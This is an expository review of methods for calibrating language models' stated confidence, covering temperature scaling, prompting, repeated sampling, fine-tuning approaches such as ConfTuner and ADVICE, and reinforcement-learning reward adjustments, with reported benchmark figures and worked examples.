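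Temperature scaling is simple when the answer is one token or one item on a fixed list, since the softmax then runs over the actual alternatives. Free-form answers have no such list, so Shen and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, yes or no, and calibrated the probability of "yes". On six sets of free-form questions, Thermometer reduced ECE from 0.127 to 0.065, while a temperature fitted on each set's own labels reached 0.029. The yes-or-no question requires an extra query, and the correction applies to the model's judgement of its answer instead of the probability with which it wrote the answer.

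Finally, the calibration set has to match both the questions people will ask the model and the procedure it will use to answer them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had two Llama models criticise and revise their own answers to MMLU questions over several rounds. Overconfidence and ECE kept rising over the rounds. A temperature fitted on the first answers would therefore be too low for the revised ones, even though the questions and weights were the same. The temperature also has to be fitted separately for each model. On the same exam questions, Jin and colleagues found that the best temperature ranged from 1.4 for Vicuna-7B to 6.4 for Mistral-7B.

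## Prompts and repeated sampling

Corrections fitted afterwards adjust whatever confidence the model reports, but that number depends a good deal on how the user asks for it. Even asking for two decimals can change it drastically, as with the film reviews in the previous section. If much of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from poor prompts, better prompts and repeated sampling should narrow it without training or access to weights or logits. This approach relies on the model following an instruction to rate its own confidence. Repeated sampling also assumes that the samples vary where the model is unsure and don't all repeat the same error.

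### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct in one reply. The user can also get the answer first, then ask how likely it is to be right. Another option is to ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, and keep the most probable one. If a model asked for the capital of Australia lists Sydney and Melbourne as well as Canberra, it has to assign some probability to them. Psychologists have found that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident too.

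*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared these prompts on GPT-3.5 and four other chat models, using trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions built around common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the GPT-3.5 results. The last two columns show the SciQ scores after temperature scaling.

| Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SciQ | ECE, TruthfulQA | SciQ ECE, scaled | SciQ Brier, scaled |
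|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.180 | 0.223 |
| One guess, one turn | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.214 |
| Four guesses, one turn | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.051 | 0.209 |
| One guess, two turns | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 | 0.203 | 0.268 |
| Four guesses, two turns | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 | 0.046 | 0.211 |

Asking for four guesses in one turn cut ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.065. Temperature scaling removed most of the same error from the one-guess prompt, and after scaling, the two prompts had almost equal Brier scores. This suggests that the extra guesses on SciQ mostly improved the scale of the confidence scores. A user with labelled questions could have made that correction afterwards, so the extra guesses are more useful to someone without labels.

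Tian and colleagues also let the models choose a phrase such as "likely" instead of a number. They converted each phrase to a probability in two ways. The first used a survey of 123 people, and the second used the model's accuracy on the calibration-set questions where it chose that phrase. The second method is histogram binning with one bin per phrase. It lowered GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ to 0.064, compared with 0.166 for the survey method.

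Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried more prompts on models of the same generation. One prompt showed the model its own answer in a new chat and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. Another asked for the model's confidence in each reasoning step, and the researchers multiplied these figures, so five steps at 90% would give 59% overall. No prompt was best in every case. When simply asked for their confidence, the models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and even GPT-4 averaged an AUROC of only 0.627.

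Better prompts often lowered ECE without improving discrimination. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it answered 93.6% correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, only because its accuracy had risen close to 100%.

### Counting how often the samples agree

Repeated sampling estimates confidence from how often a model's answers to the same question agree, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence. The samples can come from the same prompt with random token choice, from paraphrases of the question, or from prompts with a misleading hint, such as a suggested wrong answer. A confident model should keep its answer despite the hint.

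Xiong and colleagues drew five step-by-step answers per question from GPT-3.5. Measuring confidence by agreement among the answers, rather than by a single stated confidence, raised the average AUROC over five datasets from 0.564 to 0.730 and lowered ECE from 0.250 to 0.187. AUROC rose most on GSM8K, from 0.548 to 0.927, but reached only 0.656 on professional law questions.

A variant weights each vote by the confidence stated with it. If three sampled answers are Canberra, with confidences of 90%, 80% and 70%, and two are Sydney, with 60% each, Canberra gets 240 / 360 = 67%, while plain agreement would give it 60%. With five samples from GPT-4, this weighting left the average AUROC at 0.669. A more elaborate method fits probabilities to the order in which the model lists its guesses. Its AUROC was about the same (0.676), but its ECE was lower than that of plain agreement (0.069 against 0.120).

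These results seem to contradict the table above, where stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among ten samples. A likely reason is that the questions were of different kinds. In a written calculation, the model can make a different mistake in each sample, so its wrong answers vary. If it has learned a false fact, it can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample.

Agreement between samples was also a weak measure of confidence in a more recent test. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B, an open model, classify film reviews, shop products and user questions. Agreement among four samples had an average AUROC of 0.573 and an ECE of 0.296, both worse than the 0.661 and 0.235 of a single stated confidence. Asking for two guesses did better than either, with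 0.689 and 0.202. It also used 2.3 times the resources of a bare answer, while sampling used four times.

### When every sample repeats the error

Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer with 99% probability. If we draw ten samples, all ten will be Sydney about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power), so agreement will be 100% even though the answer is wrong. Drawing a hundred samples would give a more precise estimate of the 99% but would not reveal the error.

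In an invented test, a model answers each of 100 questions ten times. On 75 questions all ten samples agree, and the shared answer is right 60 times and wrong 15 times. On the other 25, the leading answer gets five of the ten votes and is right 10 times. Using the leading answer's vote share as the confidence gives an ECE of 0.175 and an AUROC of 0.68. A calibration set can fix the scale by replacing 100% with 80% and 50% with 40%, but the 15 unanimous wrong answers still get the same confidence as the 60 unanimous right ones. If the leading answer had received only five votes on those 15 questions too, AUROC would have been 0.93.

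Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's default answer. Other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors in larger models. They sampled at temperature 0.5, which turns a 90-to-10 split between two tokens into roughly 99 to 1, so the answers might have varied more for some of these errors at the usual temperature of 1.

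They then tested how well several scores separate these errors from right answers. One was semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROCs on the two datasets were 0.46 and 0.52, compared with 0.88 and 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. The first two are low largely because the errors were selected for being unanimous, and no right answer can have higher agreement than that. Asking the same model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.68.

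A second model can help because different models tend to be consistently wrong about different things. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### SteerConf: from very cautious to very confident

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) asks each question with five prompts that push the model's confidence in different directions, rather than repeating one prompt. The "very cautious" prompt warns against giving a wrong answer with high confidence and tells the model to report low confidence in almost all its answers. The "very confident" prompt does the opposite, and the other three lie in between. Despite its name, SteerConf steers the model only through prompt wording, without editing its activations, so it is a useful baseline for activation steering.

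The method assumes that a model which knows the answer will keep both its answer and its confidence steady under this pressure. It combines the five replies in four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five stated confidences.
2. Compute confidence consistency, 1 / (1 + σ/μ), which is 1 when all five numbers are equal and falls as they spread out.
3. Compute answer consistency, the share of the five replies that give the most common answer.
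4. Multiply μ by both consistencies to get the final confidence.

Say the five prompts produce confidences of 40%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 100%, and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 21 points, so confidence consistency is 1 / (1 + 0.26) = 0.79. The final confidence is 0.80 × 0.79 × 0.80 = 0.51.

Neither consistency can exceed 1, so the result is never higher than the average stated confidence. This helps with overconfident models but would make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

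Zhou and colleagues tested SteerConf on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, using seven datasets similar to those of Xiong and colleagues. For GPT-3.5 without step-by-step reasoning, average ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.207. For GPT-4 with reasoning, it fell from 0.107 to 0.072 and AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.811. But without reasoning, Llama 3's ECE on business ethics questions rose from 0.150 to 0.265, possibly because the method lowered its confidence too far.

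Five replies are better than one even without steering, so it is fairer to compare SteerConf with five samples from a single prompt. Against that baseline, SteerConf raised Llama 3's average AUROC from 0.652 to 0.745. GPT-3.5's rose only from 0.730 to 0.754, although its ECE fell from 0.187 to 0.117. The GPT-3.5 baseline figures are identical to those Xiong and colleagues published in 2023. When Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 themselves, its ordinary stated confidence had an ECE of 0.203 on GSM8K, twice the 0.101 in that comparison. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from differences between test runs.

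The prompts also lowered confidence more than they raised it. The "very cautious" prompt lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by 15 to 26 points, depending on the dataset. The "very confident" prompt raised it by at most five points, and the milder "confident" prompt slightly lowered it on all seven datasets. Most of the confidence levels were already close to 100%, so they had little room to rise.

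SteerConf can also change the answer. It picks one of the five answers according to where the final confidence falls between the lowest and highest stated confidence, so it may not pick the most common one. With this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 64.9% to 61.4%. Choosing the majority answer instead looks better for most uses. It raised accuracy to 66.8% and left ECE nearly unchanged (0.129 against 0.126), though AUROC fell from 0.751 to 0.721.

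### Weighting the stated digits

Even with a good prompt, the model uses very few confidence values. On one set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight, and it stated 95% more than half the time. This gives users few cutoffs to choose from when they want to keep only the most reliable answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To get above 98%, the user had to move to the next cutoff, which rejected 39.7%.

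Merdjanovska and colleagues recover finer differences from the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. They use the average over all of them:

confidence = sum over d of 10d × P(tens digit is d) + sum over d of d × P(units digit is d),

where d runs from 0 to 9. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7, 8 with 0.2 and 7 with 0.1, it contributes 86. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with 0.2, it adds 4, so the stated 95% becomes 90%. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which isn't strictly true, because the model picks the units digit after seeing the tens digit.

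This weighting produced between 630 and 2,227 different values per dataset, compared with at most 12 for plain stated confidence. On the film reviews, a user could now reject 28.1% of the answers and get over 98% accuracy on the rest. But average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The weighting makes the scale finer but doesn't fix the overconfidence. It needs no extra query, but it needs token probabilities, so it won't work with a provider that returns only text.

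Coarse scores can also distort comparisons between methods. A common test rejects the answers with the lowest confidence scores first, plots the accuracy of the remainder and measures the area under the curve. With few distinct scores, the curve has few real points, and joining them with straight lines credits a method with results at thresholds that no user could set. When Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the lines with steps, agreement among samples fell from first to last in a ranking of five methods.

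### How far the result depends on the protocol

The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so it varies with the prompt. Kim and Kang, whose reversed rankings we discussed earlier, took the answers and stated confidences that five open models had produced with a prompt from Tian and colleagues. They then put the same answers in different contexts and computed the token-probability confidence of each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

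With only the bare question as context, token-probability confidence averaged 0.149 and had an AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 of stated confidence. With the prompt that had produced the answer as context, it averaged 0.732 and had an AUROC of 0.757, higher than that of stated confidence. Changing the context shifted the ECE difference between token-probability and stated confidence by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the difference in the bare context (0.304).

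Most of the change came from the instruction. Adding a request for only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, moved stated confidence from an AUROC lead of 0.153 to a deficit of 0.019. The AUROC ranking never flipped when the models chose among lettered options instead of writing free text. Claims that one signal is better therefore mean little without the full prompt, at least for short free-form answers.

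Kim and Kang also tested whether a model can rate an answer when asked to. They inserted answers into the prompt and had the models supply only the probability. On TriviaQA, switching between two accepted names for the same correct answer changed confidence by 11 points on average. A correct answer got only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same confidence.

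Other evidence on rewording is less settled. The first version of *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reported that methods with good calibration or discrimination were often not robust to changes in the prompt, or failed to react when the answer changed. A later abstract, on the website of the Munich machine-learning centre MCML, describes most methods as robust to rewording but poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings. The later description is consistent with the small difference Kim and Kang found between right and wrong answers.

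Users who send low-confidence answers to a human reviewer are safest setting the threshold with the prompt the system will use. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities in one context did not carry over to another.

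## Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence

Prompting can only use whatever ability a model already has to rate its answers, and little in its training would have taught it to do that. Text written by people reflects what people find easy or hard, which may differ a lot from what is easy or hard for the model. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied human confidence, it would be overconfident on the arithmetic and underconfident on the quiz. On this view, the model needs to be trained to state its confidence, using examples of its own successes and failures.

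### Targets from groups of similar questions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to try this, using GPT-3 and arithmetic. Each training example needs a question, GPT-3's answer and the confidence it should have stated. That confidence is hard to determine because checking an answer shows only whether it is right or wrong. They therefore split the questions, mostly on addition and subtraction, into narrow types by operation, number of digits and number format, and used GPT-3's accuracy on each type as the target confidence for every answer of that type. If GPT-3 got 59% of a type right, each answer of that type, right or wrong, became an example ending in "Confidence: 59%". They trained on about 10,000 examples.

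Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these targets are crude. An answer to 10 × 10 could get a low target because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. The targets also don't train the model to distinguish right from wrong answers to questions of the same type.

They tested the model on two new sets of questions. One set contained questions with more than one acceptable answer, like "Name any prime number below 208", and the other contained multiplication and division questions. The table compares Brier scores for the trained model's stated confidence with three alternatives. For the third row, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to label its answers true or false and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. The constant is the single number that worked best on the training questions.

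| Source of confidence | Brier, several right answers | Brier, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly best on the first set, though token probability is at a disadvantage there because the probability is split among several right answers. On the second set, stated confidence only matched the constant baseline and did worse than both scores based on token probabilities. Lin and colleagues say the skill generalises well to both sets, which overstates the result on the second.

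GPT-3 may have needed little training to state its confidence, since fifty worked examples in the prompt calibrated it almost as well as fine-tuning did. In that test, though, the confidence was a weighted average over the model's five most likely tokens. Fifty examples cover only a fraction of the question types, so GPT-3 probably already had some usable information about its errors. Some of that information could be simple, because a small regression model given only the digits, the operation and the number format had a Brier score of 0.297 on the first set, against 0.290 for a fine-tuned GPT-3 in the same comparison. The gap was wider on multiplication and division, where the scores were 0.177 and 0.127.

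### Training on graded answers

Fine-tuning doesn't require grouping questions by type. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and can't tell which ones. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, the model's average loss is lowest if it reports 70% for each answer. The model can therefore learn the 70% from individual grades of right and wrong, without anyone computing it first.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained on grades in this way. They showed the model a question and an answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and fine-tuned it to predict the grade. The confidence is the probability of the "yes" token relative to "no", so this is strictly a token-probability method and the user never sees a written number. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, along with their chat versions,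 using LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

The full training set had about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets, but 1,000 were enough to beat prompting and repeated sampling, and were almost as useful as all 20,000. Additional examples helped less after about 5,000. Penalising the fine-tuned model for drifting from the original model's predictions lowered average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC barely changed (0.702 and 0.716).

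A model could predict its grades by judging each answer, or by learning which questions it tends to get wrong. To separate the two, Kapoor and colleagues kept the grades but replaced the model's answers with other, incorrect ones, so that only the questions could explain the grades. The resulting model did about as well as a small network trained on the original model's activations, but clearly worse than the model trained on the real answers. Much of the skill therefore came from learning which questions are hard, and some of it depended on the answer.

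Mistral 7B predicted which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right better than LLaMA-2 7B did itself, so estimating confidence doesn't particularly depend on self-knowledge. The method is therefore useful for commercial models that outsiders can't fine-tune, because a smaller open model can learn to grade their answers.

In a preliminary study, 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with Mistral's help. They relied more on high-confidence answers when the confidence scores were informative, and mostly ignored random scores. Informative scores helped the weakest participants most and did less for average accuracy.

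### ConfTuner and the tokenized Brier loss

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, also train on grades, but the model learns to write the number itself. After its answer, the model writes "Confidence:" followed by a whole number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner applies the softmax to the logits of these 101 numbers alone, which gives each number i a probability q_i. So q_70 is the probability that the model will write 70, given that it writes one of the allowed numbers. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

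loss(q, y) = sum over i of q_i × (y − i/100)².

The tokenized Brier score computes a squared error for each possible confidence number, then averages these errors using the model's probabilities for writing each number. If the answer is wrong and the model puts all its probability on 99, the loss is 0.98. Training changes the weights through LoRA to reduce this loss, which shifts probability towards lower numbers after wrong answers and higher ones after right answers.

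To see where this leads, let the true probability of a right answer be η. As with the ordinary Brier score, the expected squared error for writing i is

(i/100 − η)² + η(1 − η).

The expected loss is an average of these values, weighted by q_i. An average can't be smaller than the smallest value in it, so the model minimizes its expected loss by putting all its probability on the number with the smallest expected error. The second term is the same for every number, so the number closest to η has the smallest expected error. The table shows this calculation for η = 0.7.

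| What the model writes | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0.21 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 90% every time | 0.25 |
| 50% half the time, 90% half the time | 0.25 |
| 100% with probability 0.7, otherwise 0% | 0.42 |

The fourth row has the right average, 70%, but a higher loss because each number the model writes is 20 points off. The last row shows what the model would learn from ordinary fine-tuning if the training examples had "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones. It would write the two labels in the same proportions as the training examples and would never write 70%.

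This proof concerns the minimum of the loss and doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Also, if a model can't tell two kinds of answer apart, the best it can do is state their average accuracy as its confidence in both.

Li, Wu and colleagues trained three open models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, with one answer per question. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four other datasets covering trivia, school mathematics, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions. They used three baselines. The first, an ensemble, prompted the model three times and averaged its stated confidence. The other two were earlier fine-tuning methods, LACIE and SaySelf. LACIE trains on pairs of answers and favours those that are confident and right or hesitant and wrong. SaySelf bases its targets on agreement among samples. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

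| Method | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, Qwen2.5 7B | ECE, Ministral 8B | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.277 | 0.378 | 0.439 | 0.592 | 0.616 | 0.522 |
| Ensemble | 0.276 | 0.360 | 0.417 | 0.593 | 0.613 | 0.595 |
| LACIE | 0.239 | 0.340 | 0.368 | 0.623 | 0.646 | 0.580 |
| SaySelf | 0.249 | 0.341 | 0.406 | 0.592 | 0.619 | 0.574 |
| ConfTuner | 0.108 | 0.287 | 0.188 | 0.674 | 0.686 | 0.681 |

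ConfTuner had the best average on every model and took four minutes to train on four GPUs, compared with 26 minutes for LACIE and 120 minutes for SaySelf. But Qwen remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA, the training dataset, where its ECE fell only from 0.631 to 0.421.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement required fine-tuning. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041, while its AUROC rose only from 0.688 to 0.738, so most of the change was in the level of confidence. Platt scaling with the same 2,000 grades might have produced much of that change. It can be applied directly to stated confidence, although Li, Wu and colleagues maintain that existing corrections can't, and none of the baselines in the table uses it. The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger for Ministral, whose AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.520, close to chance, to 0.791, which rescaling the old numbers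 could not have achieved.

Like the earlier grading models, a fine-tuned Llama could rate the answers of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o. Llama's confidence in those answers had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

### Targets from repeated samples

Grades are easy to collect, but a single grade gives little information about how the model handles a question. A developer can learn more by sampling many answers to each question and turning the results into a training target. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) drew 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and grouped them by meaning. They used isotonic regression on graded answers to convert each group's share into a probability of being right, then fine-tuned the model to add one of five phrases to its answer, from "very low confidence"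 to "very high confidence". For example, if answers with near-total agreement are right 75% of the time, they get "high confidence". The trained model states its confidence in a single answer, so users don't need to sample it repeatedly.

They tested Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B on MMLU and on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. AUROC ranged from 0.632 to 0.784 for the trained models, compared with 0.539 to 0.587 when the same models were only prompted for their confidence. The trained models' AUROC was also 0.026 to 0.183 higher than that of a method that draws 20 samples per test question. For Llama on SocialIQA, leaving out the isotonic regression lowered AUROC from 0.784 to 0.680. The regression can't reverse the order of two answers, so it probably helped by spreading the answers better over the five phrases.

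Errors that the model repeats in every sample remain a problem, because they get the same target as unanimous right answers.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that accuracy over samples is also a poor target because it ignores how the wrong answers are distributed. Their method, CogAlign, draws ten answers to each question and computes the share that are right, a. It also computes the entropy of the wrong answers, scaled so that E = 0 if they are all the same and E = 1 if the model gives ten different ones. Ignoring refusals to answer, the target is

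- 0.25 × (1 − E) if none of the ten answers is right,
- a + 0.25 × (1 − a) × E if at least one is right.

| Ten sampled answers | Share right | CogAlign target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong, all the same | 0% | 25% |
| 10 wrong, all different | 0% | 0% |
| 1 right, 9 wrong and the same | 10% | 10% |
| 4 right, 6 wrong and the same | 40% | 40% |
| 4 right, 6 wrong and all different | 40% | 52% |

The last two rows make sense because, when the six wrong answers differ, the right one is the most common and the model is more likely to choose it. The first row is harder to justify as calibration. Li, He and colleagues want the target to reflect how firmly the model believes something, so they set it at 25% for a question to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. If the model gets one of the ten right, the target drops to 10%. They call this a measure of internal confidence, but they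 compute it only from sampled text and grades, not activations. Training on the output of a linear probe would use the model's internal state more directly.

CogAlign trains the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for stating a confidence close to the target and adding a bonus for a right answer. For a fair comparison, the same procedure can be run with plain sample accuracy as the target. On two question sets similar to the training data, CogAlign lowered Llama 3 8B's average ECE from 0.265 to 0.075, while the accuracy target lowered it to 0.102. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 0.273 to 0.078 with CogAlign and to 0.148 with the accuracy target. AUROC was also two to three points higher with CogAlign. On four other datasets, CogAlign had the lower ECE in seven of eight comparisons, though in three of the seven the difference was 0.003 or less. The extra information about wrong answers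 therefore seems to help, despite the odd targets.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

None of these methods tests whether the model's stated confidence depends on its answer. A model could learn that questions about capital cities are easy and claim 95% whether it had answered Canberra or Sydney. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, think that ignoring the answer is a main cause of overconfidence. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B up to 30 different sampled answers to the same question and found that the probabilities of the possible confidence scores were mostly almost identical after each answer. Some of this similarity is appropriate, since sampled answers to an easy question often mean the same thing. But it fits Kim and Kang's finding that confidence hardly differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

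In one ConfTuner experiment, Li, Wu and colleagues had Llama state its confidence before answering instead of afterwards. Without training, the average AUROC was 0.595 when confidence came first and 0.592 when the answer came first, so having its own answer available didn't help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. After ConfTuner training, the AUROC was 0.643 with confidence first and 0.674 with the answer first. Training therefore improved the model's ability to predict which questions it would get right, and also taught it to make some use of its answer.

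*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that producing an answer interferes with judging confidence and causes overconfidence. Before the model answers any questions, the paper's method shows it ten and asks how many it could answer correctly. The Llama results go against that hypothesis, at least for single questions. Stating confidence first gave a higher ECE both before training (0.340 versus 0.277) and after it (0.177 versus 0.108).

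ADVICE trains the model to give different confidence to different answers. From 4,000 trivia questions, Seo and colleagues kept those that the model answered correctly by default and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. The training loss adds up four terms:

- the ordinary log loss on the right answer, so that the model doesn't forget how to answer;
- a penalty if the probabilities of the confidence scores after the right and wrong answers are too similar;
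- a penalty if average confidence in the right answer isn't higher than in the wrong one by a set margin;
- the distance of the two average confidences from a total of 100%.

If the model gives the right answer 90% confidence and the wrong one 30%, the total is 120% and the last penalty is 0.2. Unlike ConfTuner's loss, these terms don't depend on how often the model is right on ordinary questions. Confidences of 95% and 5% add up to 100%, as do 70% and 30%, so the level of confidence depends partly on the chosen margin.

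The table shows results on trivia questions like those used in training (TriviaQA), on MMLU and on logic problems (LogiQA). Seo and colleagues ran ConfTuner themselves for comparison.

| Model and test | ECE, untrained | ECE, ConfTuner | ECE, ADVICE | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, ConfTuner | AUROC, ADVICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.169 | 0.052 | 0.104 | 0.562 | 0.663 | 0.770 |
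| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.269 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.582 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LogiQA | 0.538 | 0.286 | 0.230 | 0.505 | 0.544 | 0.579 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.328 | 0.081 | 0.145 | 0.516 | 0.803 | 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.708 | 0.627 |
| Mistral 7B, LogiQA | 0.518 | 0.248 | 0.356 | 0.521 | 0.631 | 0.593 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 0.219 | 0.057 | 0.062 | 0.527 | 0.827 | 0.774 |
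| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.210 | 0.110 | 0.056 | 0.501 | 0.757 | 0.659 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LogiQA | 0.391 | 0.184 | 0.119 | 0.509 | 0.714 | 0.578 |

ADVICE and ConfTuner both did much better than a prompt telling the model to consider its answer, which lowered ECE by at most 0.057. ADVICE had the lower ECE in five of the nine cases, but ConfTuner had the better AUROC in six. ADVICE should have done best on AUROC if the main problem were that models ignore their answers. Training with a proper scoring rule on ordinary graded answers seems to teach the model to use its answer about as well as a loss designed for that purpose. Combining the two methods gave a lower ECE than either alone in five of the nine cases.

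### What the training assumes

All these methods work only if the model's activations contain some sign of whether an answer is right, which training can then connect to the confidence it states. Li, Wu and colleagues tested this by keeping Llama's weights fixed and training only a linear layer on its final activations. The layer's average AUROC was 0.656, compared with 0.592 for Llama's stated confidence before fine-tuning and 0.674 for ConfTuner. So most of what ConfTuner learned was already accessible in the activations, at least for this model.

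The grades also have to be accurate. If a grader gets a random 10% of its grades wrong, answers that are right 90% of the time will be graded as right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A model trained perfectly on those grades will then state 82% confidence in them. This matters in practice because Kapoor and colleagues and Li, Wu and colleagues both used language models to grade some of the answers.

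The last assumption is that the model's knowledge stays the same after the developer computes the targets. Say a model gets 40% of questions on tax law right and learns to state 40% confidence. The developer then trains it on new legal texts, and its accuracy rises to 80%. If it keeps stating 40%, its Brier score on these questions will be 0.32, whereas an accurate 80% would score 0.16. If its stated confidence depends on activations that reflect how well it knows an answer, that confidence may rise with accuracy. If the model has only learned that tax questions are hard, it won't. The experiment with swapped answers suggests that models learn both to some extent.

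None of these experiments updates a model after its confidence training, but the GPT-3 arithmetic experiment creates a similar situation. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the types of question used for training and 65% on the questions with several right answers. The fine-tuned model was underconfident on the second set, and it seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training examples. Its accuracy rose because the questions changed, but a model that has improved since its confidence training faces the same mismatch between its current accuracy and the confidence it learned to state.

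Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence can also change its answers, which makes the confidence targets out of date. When Hager and colleagues included up to three wrong answers per question in a small model's training data, AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757, but accuracy fell from 52.9% to 44.7% because the model also learned to give wrong answers. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this by using one set of weights to answer and another to judge. They note that with a single model, the grades would change during training. A developer who updates a model can grade a new sample of 1,000 to 2,000 answers and train again, which takes little work compared with the update.

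## Rewarding calibrated confidence in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write the kinds of responses that earn high rewards. If confident text earns more than hesitant text, or a guess earns more than admitting ignorance, training will produce confident guesses. On this view, the model learned its overconfidence from the reward, so developers should change the reward. Reinforcement learning also suits a model that is still improving, because it scores each stated confidence against the answer the model has just given and doesn't rely on stored targets that could go out of date.

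### Reward models that prefer confident text

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The chatbot then learns to write responses that score well, often through an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confidence regardless of response quality. They took responses from RewardBench, a collection of paired good and bad responses, and made two copies of each, identical except that one ended with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with one from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the response was the bad one of its pair. Chat models' stated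 confidence was also more uniformly high after RLHF than before.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model on such copies until it prefers high confidence after good responses and low confidence after bad ones. PPO-C keeps the old reward model but removes the confidence score before rating the response. If r is that rating, m the running average of recent ratings and s the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the chatbot receives

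r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5).

A response rated one point above average gains a point if the model stated 100% confidence and loses a point if it stated 0%. The adjustments are reversed for a response rated one point below average.

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C requires known answers. On GSM8K's school maths problems, PPO-M lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with training on the ordinary reward model. But PPO-C's formula isn't a proper scoring rule, because the reward is linear in s. If an answer's expected score is even slightly above the average, stating 100% earns the most reward. The measured gains were also mostly in the level of confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, PPO-C cut Llama's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 when the model answered directly, while AUROC stayed at 0.58.

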